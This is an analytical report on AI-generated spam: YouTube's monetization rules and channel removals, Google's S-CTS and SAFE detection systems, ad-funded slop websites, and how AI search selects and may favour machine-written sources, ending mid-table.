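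Press coverage attributed all the removals to YouTube, but owners can also hide their own videos. An owner who does so keeps the channel's subscribers and can start again with different content, as the people who took over old Facebook pages did.

Caleb Chan, who says he co-founded a company called Virelox, wrote on X that he had lost 95 per cent of his channels in January. In April he claimed to be running more than 106 accounts and aiming for 300 by May. He said that AI helped him create an average of two channels a day. Chan was advertising his services and had reason to exaggerate, but his claims are consistent with the low cost of starting a channel. Google removes whole clusters of channels automatically, so an operator with hundreds of accounts can still lose most of them at once.

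In July 2026, YouTube divided the rule into three categories of content that it will not pay for. The table draws on Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026).

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic or repetitive | Videos that look like products of a template, or feel repetitive after several in a row | Characters meet the same situation again and again, with the same outcome |
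| Unsatisfying or off-putting | Formulas that manipulate emotions, or shocks whose only purpose is to get views | Animals in exaggerated distress, over and over |
| AI personas on sensitive topics | AI characters that pose as human experts on health, law, finance or politics | An AI "doctor" recommends remedies |

The second category describes the stray dog and trapped child videos almost exactly. YouTube says the rules are not new and that it only wanted to make them easier to understand. In Net Influencer's *YouTube’s Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content*, Matt Halprin explains that the rule applies whether or not a creator used AI. Channels that lose monetization have 21 days to appeal and can reapply after 90 days.

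Operators can also learn more from the clearer rules about what to avoid. The third category applies to AI characters, but the network that Tani describes used hired actors, so it was already outside that category when YouTube published it. Riddance had been tracking the network for months and believed that the operators used real faces to escape YouTube's AI labels. The actors read formulaic scripts that appeared to be at least partly AI-written. Seven accounts, for example, used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold."

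Chan called such presenters "ghost creators". One casting advertisement connected to his companies offered $26 per video. At the $2 per 1,000 views that Kapwing's estimates imply, a video would need 13,000 views to cover that fee, and one of the network's videos had more than 474,000. The network's 45 million views would be worth about $90,000 at that rate, though advertisers may pay more to reach older Americans. An operator can therefore add a person to an AI-written video and still keep production cheap.

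Chan told Semafor that Virelox is an independent publisher with more than 50 writers, editors, researchers and hosts, and that it uses no deepfake avatars, AI-generated news anchors or spam bots. He also denied any connection to the pro-Trump channel on which "Felmon" appeared. One of the actors said he worked for a broker called "Casgains", the name of an earlier Chan venture. The dashboard that listed several of the channels as "anti-Dem" also carried the Casgains brand.

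On 3 September, a day after Tani's article, YouTube announced that it had terminated 20 channels for spam. *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'* (Tani and Massara, 2026) reports that these were the 13 channels named in Tani's article and seven related ones. The Next Web points out that YouTube removed them for spam and deception, not falsehood, and that it had also removed channels in August only after a Semafor story. An operator creating two channels a day, as Chan claimed to do, could replace 20 in ten days. The new channels would start without subscribers, so losing an established audience is probably a bigger setback than having to replace the channels.

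How YouTube counts views may affect producers as much as its payment rules do. According to *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop* (Mendez, 2026), creators quickly predicted a flood of AI slop after YouTube announced a change to the count in August.

### Asking viewers what they think

YouTube is also testing a survey that asks viewers to rate AI slop on a five-point scale (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*). LinkedIn has a button for reporting AI slop. Both collect users' stated judgements, whereas engagement-based ranking has to infer them from behaviour. Milli and colleagues' Twitter study showed that stated and inferred judgements can differ, and Immorlica and colleagues proposed occasional user feedback for the same reason.

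A platform chooses whom to survey, so its surveys reach people who have no strong feelings about a video. Anyone can report a video, but reports come mainly from people annoyed enough to act, and an organised group can mass-report a creator it dislikes. Halprin said that the number of times viewers have flagged a video plays no part in whether YouTube pays a channel. This protects creators from such campaigns, but it also means that the number of genuine complaints does not affect the decision.

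Surveys produce few answers per video. If YouTube surveyed viewers after one view in 1,000 and 5 per cent replied, a video with a million views would get 50 answers, and one with 10,000 views would usually get none. With 50 answers, a result of 30 per cent would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. YouTube could pool the answers for a whole channel, or train a model to predict how viewers would answer, much as X predicts whether users will report a post. Producers would then have a new prediction to try to influence.

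Viewers who rate a video as AI slop are partly guessing how it was made. A bizarre cartoon would probably score badly, while a polished false news report read by an actor might do well, even though it could do more harm. Surveys also don't work for videos aimed at very young children, who cannot answer them. Constantin also reports a concern that Google could use the answers to train its own video models. Ratings of which videos look artificial would help anyone trying to make a generator's output look more real.

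### Creators who never show their faces

TechNews' *YouTube 加強審核 AI 垃圾內容，不露臉創作者慘遭池魚之殃* (2026), from Taiwan, notes that "faceless" channels, which never show a presenter, existed for years before the AI boom, and that many belong to individuals who stay off camera for privacy or style. Some of these creators complain that YouTube now treats their work more strictly because AI channels often use the same format. Constantin also writes that YouTube's algorithm now favours presenters who appear on camera.

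The complaint is plausible, but nobody outside YouTube has measured the effect. A faceless creator's views could also fall because thousands of AI channels now compete for the same viewers, even if the ranking hasn't changed. YouTube could tell these two causes apart by checking whether it recommends human-made faceless videos less than on-camera ones with similar early responses.

YouTube's payment rules partly support the complaint. They do not require creators to show their faces, but channels that reuse other people's material can satisfy reviewers more easily if the creator is visible. The rules also exclude image slideshows and scrolling text with little commentary from payment, and some people make these by hand. Reviewers looking for signs of a real author may well count a visible face as one.

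A face on camera is poor evidence of human work, because operators can hire someone to appear for $26. A rule or ranking that favoured faces would cost ghost creators very little, but people who stay off camera for privacy would have to give up that privacy or lose income.

### Do viewers want it?

Some viewers may be happy with these videos. Emily Thorson, a political scientist quoted by Syracuse University's Maxwell School, argues that people who watch short videos purely for entertainment care only whether a video is entertaining. People who come to learn or to take part in a community are more likely to object to AI-generated content. On this view, being made by AI does not make the monkey videos worse for a viewer who enjoys them.

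That defence is reasonable for the monkey but weak for invented news, because a viewer can enjoy a report on the collapse of California and be misled by it. View counts also don't measure how many people want even the harmless videos, because they depend on what YouTube chose to show. A better test would let viewers choose to see fewer AI videos and record how many did. Fairplay wants parents to have a setting like this.

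YouTube's position is close to Thorson's. Mohan told Wired that being 75 per cent AI-generated rather than 5 per cent makes a video no better or worse, and that "What's important is that it was done by a human being." Stuff (2026) reports that Halprin told creators YouTube wants to encourage and pay for more high-quality AI videos, but will not pay for a lot of very similar, generic videos with no real narrative. The company has commercial reasons for drawing the line there. It supplies creators with Google's own generators, and it warns in its payment rules that every creator earns less when advertisers lose trust.

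## Google's systems for removing networks of channels

YouTube removed the ghost-creator channels in September 2026, after journalists had named most of them. Google, which owns YouTube, is building software to find such networks itself, and its researchers described two systems in 2026. The Scalable Cluster Termination System (S-CTS) looks for clusters of accounts that seem to share an operator or script, and removes those that mass-produce AI content. The Scaled Abuse Forensics Examiner (SAFE) uses a set of AI agents to investigate a suspicious cluster much as a human analyst would.

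The researchers refer only to an online video platform. Outlook Respawn notes that Google has not confirmed the platform is YouTube, though YouTube is the obvious candidate.

Producers face pressure from ranking, which affects how much a channel earns, and from Google's detection systems, which affect how long it can keep earning. Google adjusts its detectors when producers change their methods, and the ranking system also keeps changing.

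### Why Google looks at groups of channels

Platforms can block repeated spam by computing a short code, called a hash, from each file they remove and checking new uploads for the same code. This fails against generated spam because every run of a generator produces a new file. In *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, the full paper on S-CTS, Mathur, Liu and colleagues also describe operators who keep altering their output so that each video stays just within the rules while steering viewers to scams elsewhere.

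A reviewer who sees one such video may find no reason to remove it, because the pattern is visible only when channels are compared. In the network of AI news channels that DFRLab examined, "Word Power 360" and "Top Stories Now" could each pass for a small independent outlet, but they used the same thumbnails, and some "Word Power 360" videos still carried "Top Stories Now" branding.

Grouping channels also lets a platform combine weak evidence. Suppose three traits each match by chance in one of every 20 pairs of unrelated channels. If the traits are independent, all three will match in only one pair in 8,000. The true rate is higher because real traits are not independent, and two strangers who use the same popular software will share several.

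The third advantage is that one decision covers many videos, which saves work. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* lists 4.8 million channels removed in one quarter, together with 54.2 million videos, or about 11 per channel. Google already removes political networks as groups. Its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) includes 110 YouTube channels linked to Chile that shared content about Colombia's presidential election.

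YouTube's written rules allow the same approach to commercial spam. Its *Spam Policy* covers coordinated networks of channels and forbids using AI to produce large volumes of similar content, but permits a few variations of a video.

### How S-CTS reaches a decision

The first component looks for accounts that the same person or script probably controls. It uses signals that only the platform can see, such as when accounts are active, how they use the service and the metadata left by AI tools. A second component scores content for signs of automated production, including similar scripts and visual features. A cluster becomes a candidate for removal when its accounts appear closely related and its channels carry similar synthetic content.

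A language model then scores each channel. Processing every frame of every video would cost too much, so an earlier stage condenses the frames, sound, transcripts and titles into a short text summary for the model to read. That stage also takes into account how soon a new channel starts uploading and how fast it continues. The model, a specialised version of a system such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, looks for stories that follow a template and publishing speeds that no person could manage, rather than the malformed hands that identified early AI images.

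S-CTS removes a channel automatically if the score passes a high threshold, approves it automatically if the model rates it as authentic with high confidence, and leaves the cases in between to human reviewers. Mathur and colleagues write that the system targets clusters in which "a certain percentage of channels" show synthetic patterns, but they don't give the percentage.

### What the test results show

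Precision and recall measure the language model's performance. For removals, precision is the share of removed channels that deserved removal, and recall is the share of offending channels that the model removed. For approvals, precision is the share of approved channels that were acceptable. Mathur and colleagues report results for three kinds of content.

| Content | Automatic decision | Precision | Recall |
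|---|---|---|---|
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Remove | 95% | 83% |
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Approve | 93% | 95% |
| Sexual content | Remove | 95% | 68% |
| Sexual content | Approve | 88% | 95% |
| Shock and gore | Approve | 72% | 95% |

In both categories with removal figures, five in every 100 removals are mistakes. Google sets the removal threshold high to protect legitimate creators who use AI, which lowers recall. The model misses 17 of every 100 offending story channels and 32 of every 100 offending sexual ones. If the two kinds were equally common at first, sexual channels would make up about 65 per cent of those left before human review.

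The figures are worse for shock and gore, which Google classifies under child safety. Of every 100 such channels that the model approves, 28 break the rules, and the paper gives no removal results for this category. The precision figures also depend on the share of offending channels in the test data, which the paper does not report.

The results also do not cover the newest generators, such as Sora and Kling. Mathur and colleagues had too few labelled examples from these models, so they only hypothesize that the system can keep up with them.

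### Versions that disagree

Google has published different accounts of S-CTS under the same title. Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) describe a system in use on a major platform that removed 50,000 clusters, containing 130,000 channels, in six months. It saved about 83 hours of human review. Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) leave out the removals and describe a system that sorts clusters for further action. They tested it on 16,250 candidate channels a week and report that it wrongly flags under 0.05 per cent of legitimate channels. It routes 74 per cent of cases automatically and saves more than 1,100 hours a week. The full paper gives neither set of totals but reports an overturn rate of under 1 per cent.

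These figures are hard to reconcile. Removing 130,000 channels in six months means about 5,000 a week. If they came from a weekly pool of 16,250 and the language model's 95 per cent precision applied, about 250 removals a week would be mistakes. With 83 per cent recall, the false positive rate would be about 2.4 per cent, nearly 50 times the reported maximum of 0.05 per cent. The reported precision and false positive rate could both hold only if fewer than about one in 90 candidates were spam, which would be odd for channels that Google had already flagged as suspicious.

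The most likely explanation is that the numbers describe different parts of the system. The 95 per cent applies to the language model, while the lower error rate may include the check that accounts are related. In that case, that check prevents most mistakes, but Google has not published figures that would confirm this. The time savings differ just as widely. Saving 83 hours over 130,000 channels is about two seconds per channel, whereas saving 1,100 hours a week is about five and a half minutes for each case routed automatically.

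If the platform is YouTube, S-CTS accounts for a small part of its enforcement. YouTube removed 4.2 million channels for spam in the quarter mentioned above, so 130,000 in six months would be about 1.5 per cent of removals at that pace. Totals vary widely, and YouTube said it had removed more than 12 million channels in 2025 but 20.5 million in the last quarter of 2023 alone (Stewart, 2025, *Lazy AI moderation is destroying YouTubers’ livelihoods after 12m+ accounts deleted*). Since the second quarter of 2025, the company has counted a channel only once even if it broke several rules, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

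The clusters were also small, averaging 2.6 channels. If every cluster had at least two, then at least 20,000 of the 50,000 clusters had exactly two. YouTube defended its totals on X after criticism from an animator who had lost his channel, pointing out that a single scam account can have hundreds of channels. A network of two or three channels is a much smaller target, and from outside it can look like a hobbyist with a second channel.

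### SAFE and the synthetic gap

*The Synthetic Gap*, by Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, addresses the clusters of channels that existing signals miss. The videos in these clusters differ too much for software to group them as repeats, but a human analyst can still recognise the operators by their habits. Analysts cannot work through enough cases, so SAFE divides the analyst's job among several AI agents.

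A coordinating program, the root agent, receives a suspicious cluster and assigns tasks to three specialist agents. One maps the connections between the accounts. Another examines timing and technical traces, and might find, in the paper's example, that every channel in a cluster runs the same operating system version and uploads within the same five-second window. The third examines the content. The root agent then checks their findings against one another and gives a verdict on the whole cluster.

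The content specialist has two parts. A language model trained on past cases checks for breaches of existing rules. A second model, given only a few examples, checks for content that violates the "spirit" of a rule without breaking its wording. An unwritten standard will be harder for producers to work around, but also harder for honest creators to follow. A written explanation of each verdict would help, since a reviewer could check the reasons and not just a score.

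The paper takes its title from the synthetic gap, the time between the appearance of a new method of generating spam and the arrival of a countermeasure. The length of the gap matters because cheap channels pay for themselves quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a channel costs $50 to set up and earns $5 a day until Google removes it. The operator makes a profit of $250 if the gap is 60 days, $100 if it is 30 days, and nothing if it is ten. If better tools cut the set-up cost to $10, Google would have to respond within two days to prevent a profit.

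Mathur and colleagues plan to measure how often SAFE agrees with human analysts, how many new trends it finds and how much time it saves per case, but they report no results. In the abstract on Google's research site, Jalali, Wang and colleagues (2026) mention "early deployment results" that show faster investigations, but they give no figures. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SAFE uses 4 AI agents to investigate YouTube slop networks*, notes that the paper is three pages long and dates from May 2026. He found no mention of Google Search in it, although trade coverage had suggested that SAFE might be part of a September update against search spam.

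None of the planned metrics would measure the length of the gap. Investigating a cluster faster shortens only part of it, since someone must first notice the new method. A system can also score well on agreement with analysts by repeating their mistakes.

### How the two sides adapt

Google's papers describe two ways to update a detector quickly. The first is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a language model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. For a layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 table of parameters, a rank-8 add-on has 65,536 numbers to train, compared with about 16.8 million in full retraining. The second is automatic prompt optimization, in which software tries different wordings of the model's instructions and keeps those that classify labelled examples best. Mathur and colleagues expect to retrain an add-on rapidly whenever producers adopt a new generator,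 and to use language models daily to look for new kinds of spam.

Producers can adapt without understanding these systems, because newcomers copy the channels that are still up. The full S-CTS paper and the SAFE paper both state that operators deliberately change their output to avoid detection. This is plausible, but neither paper measures it. To show it, Google would need to publish a detector's weekly recall before and after each update.

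Detection therefore selects among producers, and what it selects for depends on the costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing a channel costs its owner $100 in set-up and lost audience. Then

monthly profit = revenue − production cost − (chance of removal × $100)

| Producer | Revenue | Production cost | Monthly chance of removal | Profit without removals | Profit with removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
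| Template videos | $100 | $10 | 50% | $90 | $40 |
| Template videos that are harder to detect | $100 | $20 | 10% | $80 | $70 |
| Better videos | $120 | $60 | 2% | $60 | $58 |

If each of the three kinds of video starts with a third of producers, the replicator rule predicts that after ten rounds without removals, about 75 per cent of producers will make plain template videos, 24 per cent harder-to-detect template videos and 1 per cent better videos. With removals, almost none make plain template videos, the share making better videos rises to 13 per cent, and the share making harder-to-detect template videos rises to 86 per cent.

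Better videos become the most profitable kind if Google catches more than 22 per cent of the hidden ones each month, or if losing a channel costs more than $250. Judging channels in groups may raise the catch rate, because content farms keep their costs down by reusing scripts and tools, and that reuse exposes the cluster. Generators make clusters harder to detect by making variety cheap. YouTube's *Channel or account terminations* bars an owner who loses one channel from running any other, which makes each removal expensive if YouTube can recognise the owner.

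Repetition and inhuman speed are signs of mass production. Even if no channel could hide these signs, a detector that looks for them would catch only the channels that show them. An operator who worked more slowly and varied the scripts could still publish invented news.

### Evidence that would settle it

Google could keep running an old copy of its detector on each month's uploads, and have people who cannot see its scores rate a random sample of the videos that users watched. If the old detector flags fewer videos but the raters find as much spam as before, producers have become harder to detect. If the raters also find less spam, producers have improved or left. The viewer surveys that Constantin describes could supply some of these ratings, since they do not depend on the detector.

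Google could get stronger evidence from an experiment that delayed removals in randomly chosen, low-harm categories and compared what producers published there and elsewhere. It could also report how many views each cluster had collected before removal, because an operator who loses a cluster before it earns anything learns a different lesson from one who loses it after a profitable year. Google already reports this for individual videos. In the same quarterly data, 55 per cent of removed videos had no views and 1.3 per cent had more than 10,000.

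The little evidence from outside Google suggests that replacement is at least as common as adaptation. While DFRLab was studying the network, some channels disappeared and others with the same signs of AI production appeared. On 23 March 2026, 23 of the 26 channels were still active, so their operators had little reason to change anything. However, DFRLab found the channels by their visible similarities, so it would have missed any whose operators had learned to hide those similarities.

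### Owners of several legitimate channels

Many honest owners run several channels. A broadcaster may have one for each region, a creator one for each language and an agency one for each client. These channels often share staff, equipment, scripts and thumbnail designs, so software that looks for related accounts will correctly identify them as related.

Mathur and colleagues present the focus on clusters as a safeguard for individuals who experiment with AI tools. It protects someone with a single channel, but an owner of several already meets the cluster condition and depends entirely on the content score. The unstated percentage matters most to these owners. If half the channels in a cluster were enough, a person with one AI-narrated story channel and one handmade cooking channel could lose both.

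A wrongful termination on YouTube can spread to other channels, because the rules ban the owner from running any others, and the ban also covers channels in which the owner appears prominently. For example, an owner might have ten channels, each with a 1 per cent chance of wrongful removal. If the errors are independent and one removal leads to the removal of the rest, the owner has nearly a 10 per cent chance of losing all ten.

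Any system that removes related accounts can link channels by mistake. In November 2025, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that YouTube had removed the channel of Enderman, a technology creator with more than 350,000 subscribers, after linking it to a Japanese channel with copyright strikes. Enderman said the two had no connection, and YouTube restored the channel. The case concerned copyright, and there is no evidence that S-CTS was involved.

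Wrongful removals may be more common than the overturn rate of under 1 per cent. If 5 per cent of removals were wrong and only one wronged owner in ten appealed successfully, Google would overturn 0.5 per cent. According to PPC Land, YouTube reviews only one appeal per termination. When it rechecked hundreds of complaints in November 2025, it upheld the vast majority of the terminations and reversed a handful. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that platforms in the EU reversed about 30 per cent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested, though many of those decisions imposed lesser penalties than termination.

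Outside review has been slow to help creators. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* describes the case of Chase Car, a channel about electric vehicles. By its creator's account, an automated system cut off the channel's income, a human reviewer cleared it, and YouTube terminated it for spam months later. An EU-certified dispute body found the termination wrongful, but YouTube had not acted on the ruling. Appeals Centre Europe, another such body, hears disputes over suspended accounts, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube cases because YouTube had sent it no content.

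YouTube began testing a milder penalty in October 2026. The test gives channels the option to review their videos and edit or delete those that may break the rules (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube is testing new fixes for spam violations*). Eligible owners who face termination for spam have 30 days to do so, according to *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank* (Oberoi, 2026). They can also delete every video and keep their subscribers, channel name and right to earn. This gives honest owners time to correct mistakes, but it also weakens the penalty for spam operators, who can keep their audience.

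## Ad-funded websites and AI search

A content farm with its own websites can earn money without a platform's payment programme by selling advertising space through automated auctions open to almost any site. It still needs visitors, and most sites get them from ranking systems such as search engines and news feeds.

### How a page earns money

When a visitor opens a page, the page sends out an ad request for each advertising slot, offering it for sale. Advertisers' software bids for the slot in a fraction of a second, and the winner's advertisement appears. Each appearance is an impression, and advertisers usually pay per 1,000 impressions. The industry calls this programmatic advertising. Sites that exist mainly to hold advertisements are known as "made for advertising" sites.

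Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, describe AutoBait, their name for a network of more than 200 lifestyle sites whose operators accidentally left their prompts visible in the sites' code. In the prompts, the operators asked for slide shows with the most shocking points in the first five to ten slides, and for pictures that look like casual phone photos. The three researchers work for DoubleVerify, an ad measurement firm that sells a tool for avoiding such sites.

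Each AutoBait slide costs four cents to generate, and the longest articles have 56 slides, so a page costs at most $2.24. A slide can hold eight advertisements, which change every few seconds, so someone who clicks through all 56 slides sees at least 448 advertisements. At an illustrative rate of $1 per 1,000 impressions, five such readers cover the cost of the page. Most visitors presumably leave much earlier, which is why the prompts put the shocking slides first.

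Because each visitor can be worth several cents, some farms buy traffic. If a visitor costs five cents and sees 60 advertisements at the same rate, the farm makes a profit of one cent. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* describes advertisements that use AI-generated women to promise a virtual girlfriend but lead to pages of AI text and more advertisements. According to DoubleVerify, networks of these sites drew over 2 million visits a month in early 2026, and their operators could replace the advertisements within hours. Search penalties have little effect on farms that buy their visitors.

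Others buy whole publications. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) report in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* that Brown Brothers Media bought established sites about subjects such as space travel and parenting and filled them with thousands of AI-generated articles a month. The company claimed in 2025 that its network had passed 50 million page views a month, a figure that outsiders can't easily check. The operators who took over old Facebook pages gained an existing audience in much the same way.

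### How much there is

Monthly ad requests to AI slop pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September, according to DoubleVerify data that Flynn and Fischer (2026) reported for Axios in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*. The total depends on what DoubleVerify's software flags when it checks sites for AI-generated content and signs of poor quality, so better detection would raise the count even if the web stayed the same.

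An ad request means only that a page loaded and offered a slot, not that anyone bid, that an ad appeared or that a person was looking. The number of requests per visitor also varies widely. Fewer than 2 million complete readings of AutoBait's longest articles would produce 834 million requests, but so would a much larger number of short visits to ordinary pages. Farms can also raise the total by adding slots to existing pages.

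Flynn and Fischer also report that the number of slop sites rose more than fivefold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while their traffic quadrupled. Average traffic per site therefore fell by about a fifth or more, as would happen if newcomers were copying the format faster than its audience grew.

Counts of the sites differ by a factor of more than 70 because they cover different things. NewsGuard (2026) looks for news and information sites. The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG, 2026), an advertising-industry body, examined where a group of large advertisers' money went. DeepSee, which rates websites for advertisers, gave Digiday the largest count.

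| Who counted | What counts | Method | Number of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | News sites with a substantial amount of undisclosed AI content that readers would take for human work | AI detector, then human analysts | 3,006 in March 2026 |
| TAG | Low-value, mass-produced AI sites in the advertisers' records | Classification by two outside firms | 11,552 in early 2026 |
| DeepSee | Domains on its AI slop block list | Its own classification | 221,194 in 2026, up from 96,791 a year earlier |

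NewsGuard was adding 300 to 500 sites a month. If that continued, its list would have reached about 5,600 to 7,400 sites by December. Not all the sites are run for advertising money, since NewsGuard links 358 of the 3,006 on its list to a pro-Russian influence operation. Both NewsGuard and DeepSee sell their lists to advertisers.

TAG's analysis gives the best estimate of the money involved, putting AI slop at between 1.3 and 2.4 per cent of programmatic spending on the open web in the first quarter of 2026. The lower figure comes from checking individual pages, with people verifying those that software flagged, and the higher one from classifying whole domains. TAG also found that 88 per cent of slop counted as made for advertising. According to the *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), all made-for-advertising sites took 1.1 per cent of spending that quarter. If the overlap is similar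 when measured in money, the lower estimate roughly fits that total, but the higher one doesn't, because it implies that slop made for advertising alone took about 2.1 per cent.

The slop pages also did well on the measures that advertisers use to avoid bad sites. Invalid traffic, such as bots, made up 0.05 per cent of their visits, against 0.32 per cent elsewhere, and a larger share of their advertisements were visible on screen. Advertisers paid $7.08 per 1,000 good-quality impressions on slop pages and $6.15 on clean ones. PPC Land's *AI slop wins premium grades 70% of the time* explains that operators build these sites to load fast, show measurable advertisements and avoid bots, because their income depends on passing the checks. The checks are a proxy for a worthwhile page, but none of them measures the quality of the text.

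### Google's spam rules

Google prohibits "scaled content abuse", which it defines as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help users. The rule covers unoriginal pages of little value however they are made, so it allows AI-written pages that are useful. Sites that break it may rank lower or disappear from the results.

A separate Google rule forbids buying an expired domain and using its reputation to rank worthless content. It wouldn't obviously apply to a publication that was still running when it changed owners. Google also restricts outside content that a site hosts mainly to exploit the site's ranking, but a new owner's articles aren't outside content. That leaves the rule on scaled content, which requires Google to judge the articles' purpose and value.

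Google changed how it enforces these rules with spam updates in March, June and August 2026. The March update rolled out worldwide in less than a day, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google March 2026 Spam Update Unleashed (& Finished)* (2026). *August 2026 Google Spam Update Case Studies*, from the search consultancy GSQi, describes a site that stopped appearing for more than 14,000 searches, and pages whose added text a detector rated as almost certainly AI-generated. Case studies of sites that lost traffic can't show how many farms escaped.

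Nobody outside the search optimization industry appears to have measured how much search traffic AI-written sites lost. Data from DoubleVerify, which doesn't sell search optimization, offer an indirect check. Ad requests to slop pages grew about four and a half times between January and September, a period that includes all three updates. The updates evidently didn't stop the growth, but they may have slowed it. Farms may also have replaced search visitors with ones they bought or found on social networks.

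### When an AI summary chooses the sources

A traditional search engine lists pages and leaves the user to pick one. AI search retrieves some pages, has a language model write an answer from them, and cites a few as sources. Google's AI Overviews, which appear above its ordinary results, are one example, and ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Gemini work in a similar way.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that, in a set of real users' searches, 51.5 per cent showed AI Overviews. They appeared for 94.6 per cent of requests for simple explanations but only 17.4 per cent of shopping searches. Content farms publish many explanations and how-to articles, so the summaries compete directly with their pages.

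The user may not need to visit any page after reading the answer. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a finding that people clicked a link inside an AI summary in only 1 per cent of visits to pages that showed one. Suppose a page used to get 10,000 visitors from 100,000 monthly searches for a question, and is now one of five sources in a summary. If 1 per cent of searches lead to a click, split equally among the five sources, the page's visitors fall to 200. Legitimate publishers lose money in the same way, since *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that well over half of the pages cited carry display advertising.

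A company that sells products can gain from an AI answer that recommends them, even if nobody clicks a link in it. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing pages so that AI systems cite them or repeat their contents. It adapts search engine optimization, the older practice of raising a page's position in search results. Respectable publishers are entering the GEO market too. Davies (2026), in *The Daily Mail tests GEO with brands ahead of AI visibility product*, reports that the British newspaper was running about a dozen tests with brands and planned to sell the service in 2027.

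AI search selects sources differently from ordinary search. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30 per cent of the domains that AI Overviews cited were missing from the first page of ordinary results. On average, the cited domains were more credible than those on the first page. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that AI search favoured less popular domains, and those with more structured pages, easier text and more links to reputable sources. A content farm can build the structure, easy text and links into a template, and the preference for less popular domains removes an advantage that established sites used to have.

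A claim can get into AI search answers quickly. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but this did not happen for most of the other topics in the experiment. An invented term has no competing pages, so a system that looks it up has few other sources to use. A content farm would probably find it much harder to change an answer about a common illness than one about an obscure product.

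On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* notes that the clarification added no new rules. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, reports that a Cornell Tech paper shows why the policy is difficult to enforce at the source. One difficulty is that clear headings, plain language and good references also help human readers, so a page optimized for citation can look like a well-written one.

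### Whether language models prefer machine-written text

If AI search favoured text that sounds like its own, content farms would have an advantage that human writers could gain only by imitating AI. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to see how often they cited AI-generated text. Pangram, the detector that NewsGuard uses, classed about 16 per cent of the cited sources as AI-generated.

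That figure alone doesn't show that the system favours AI-generated pages. If 16 per cent of the relevant pages on the web were AI-generated, a system that chose among them at random would give the same result. The pool of pages it can draw on may also be skewed, because reputable news sites block AI companies' crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, as Allaham and Diakopoulos point out.

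An audit by Kakimov and colleagues comes closer to testing for a preference. According to *User First Intelligence*, they found that AI Overviews on subjects such as health and money cited AI-generated documents more often than human ones, even after controlling for each document's search ranking. This suggests that any bias arises at least partly when the system chooses which retrieved pages to cite.

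Researchers have run laboratory tests on the earlier step, retrieval. A neural retriever turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Researchers can test a retriever by giving it two passages with nearly the same meaning, one written by a person and one by a language model, and checking which it ranks higher. Several studies found that retrievers tended to rank the language model's passage higher, which is known as source bias.

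*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces retrievers' bias toward machine text to their training data. Retrievers learn from passages that do and don't answer a question. In common datasets, the two groups differ in fluency and word choice much as machine text differs from human text, so the retriever can learn to treat polish as a sign of relevance. The researchers tried two changes, and both reduced the bias.

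*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) shows that retrievers can favour either human or AI text, depending on their training data. After further training on a collection of human-written passages, a retriever called Contriever favoured human text, scoring 96.4 on a scale where zero means no preference. After training on a machine-written version of the same collection, it favoured AI text, scoring −49.7. The researchers warn of a loop in which retrievers trained on a web full of AI text learn to rank such text higher, which gives producers a reason to publish more.

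These experiments used research models, and a search company that knew about the bias could correct for it. Given the results, the preference for machine-generated text is probably not inherent, and it may change when a company retrains its system.

### The publishers' game

Publishers will change their pages in response to what an AI search system cites, and those changes will alter the system's answers. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, model this as a game. Each publisher has one page, represented as a point in a space where similar pages are close together. A publisher can move the page but incurs a penalty for moving it away from what they originally wanted to say.

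The platform builds its answer from the k pages closest to the question:

answer = α × (average of those k pages) + (1 − α) × z

Here z is what the model would have answered without any sources, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight that it gives the pages. The platform then divides the credit for the answer among the publishers, giving more to those whose pages are closer to it. Each publisher's payoff is

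payoff = share of the credit − λ × (distance moved from the original page)

where λ is the cost of moving and distance is squared. Earlier models of search had publishers aiming at a fixed question, while here every edit also moves the answer that the others are aiming at. The publishers take turns, and any publisher who can improve their payoff does so. The game settles if nobody can gain by moving.

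Dekel and colleagues compare three ways of dividing the credit. Winner-takes-all gives all the credit to the closest page. Softmax, a formula common in machine learning, gives every page a share that shrinks smoothly with distance. The linear rule starts from equal shares and adjusts each in proportion to how much closer the page is than the other pages are on average.

| Rule | The answer uses every page | The answer uses only the closest pages |
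|---|---|---|
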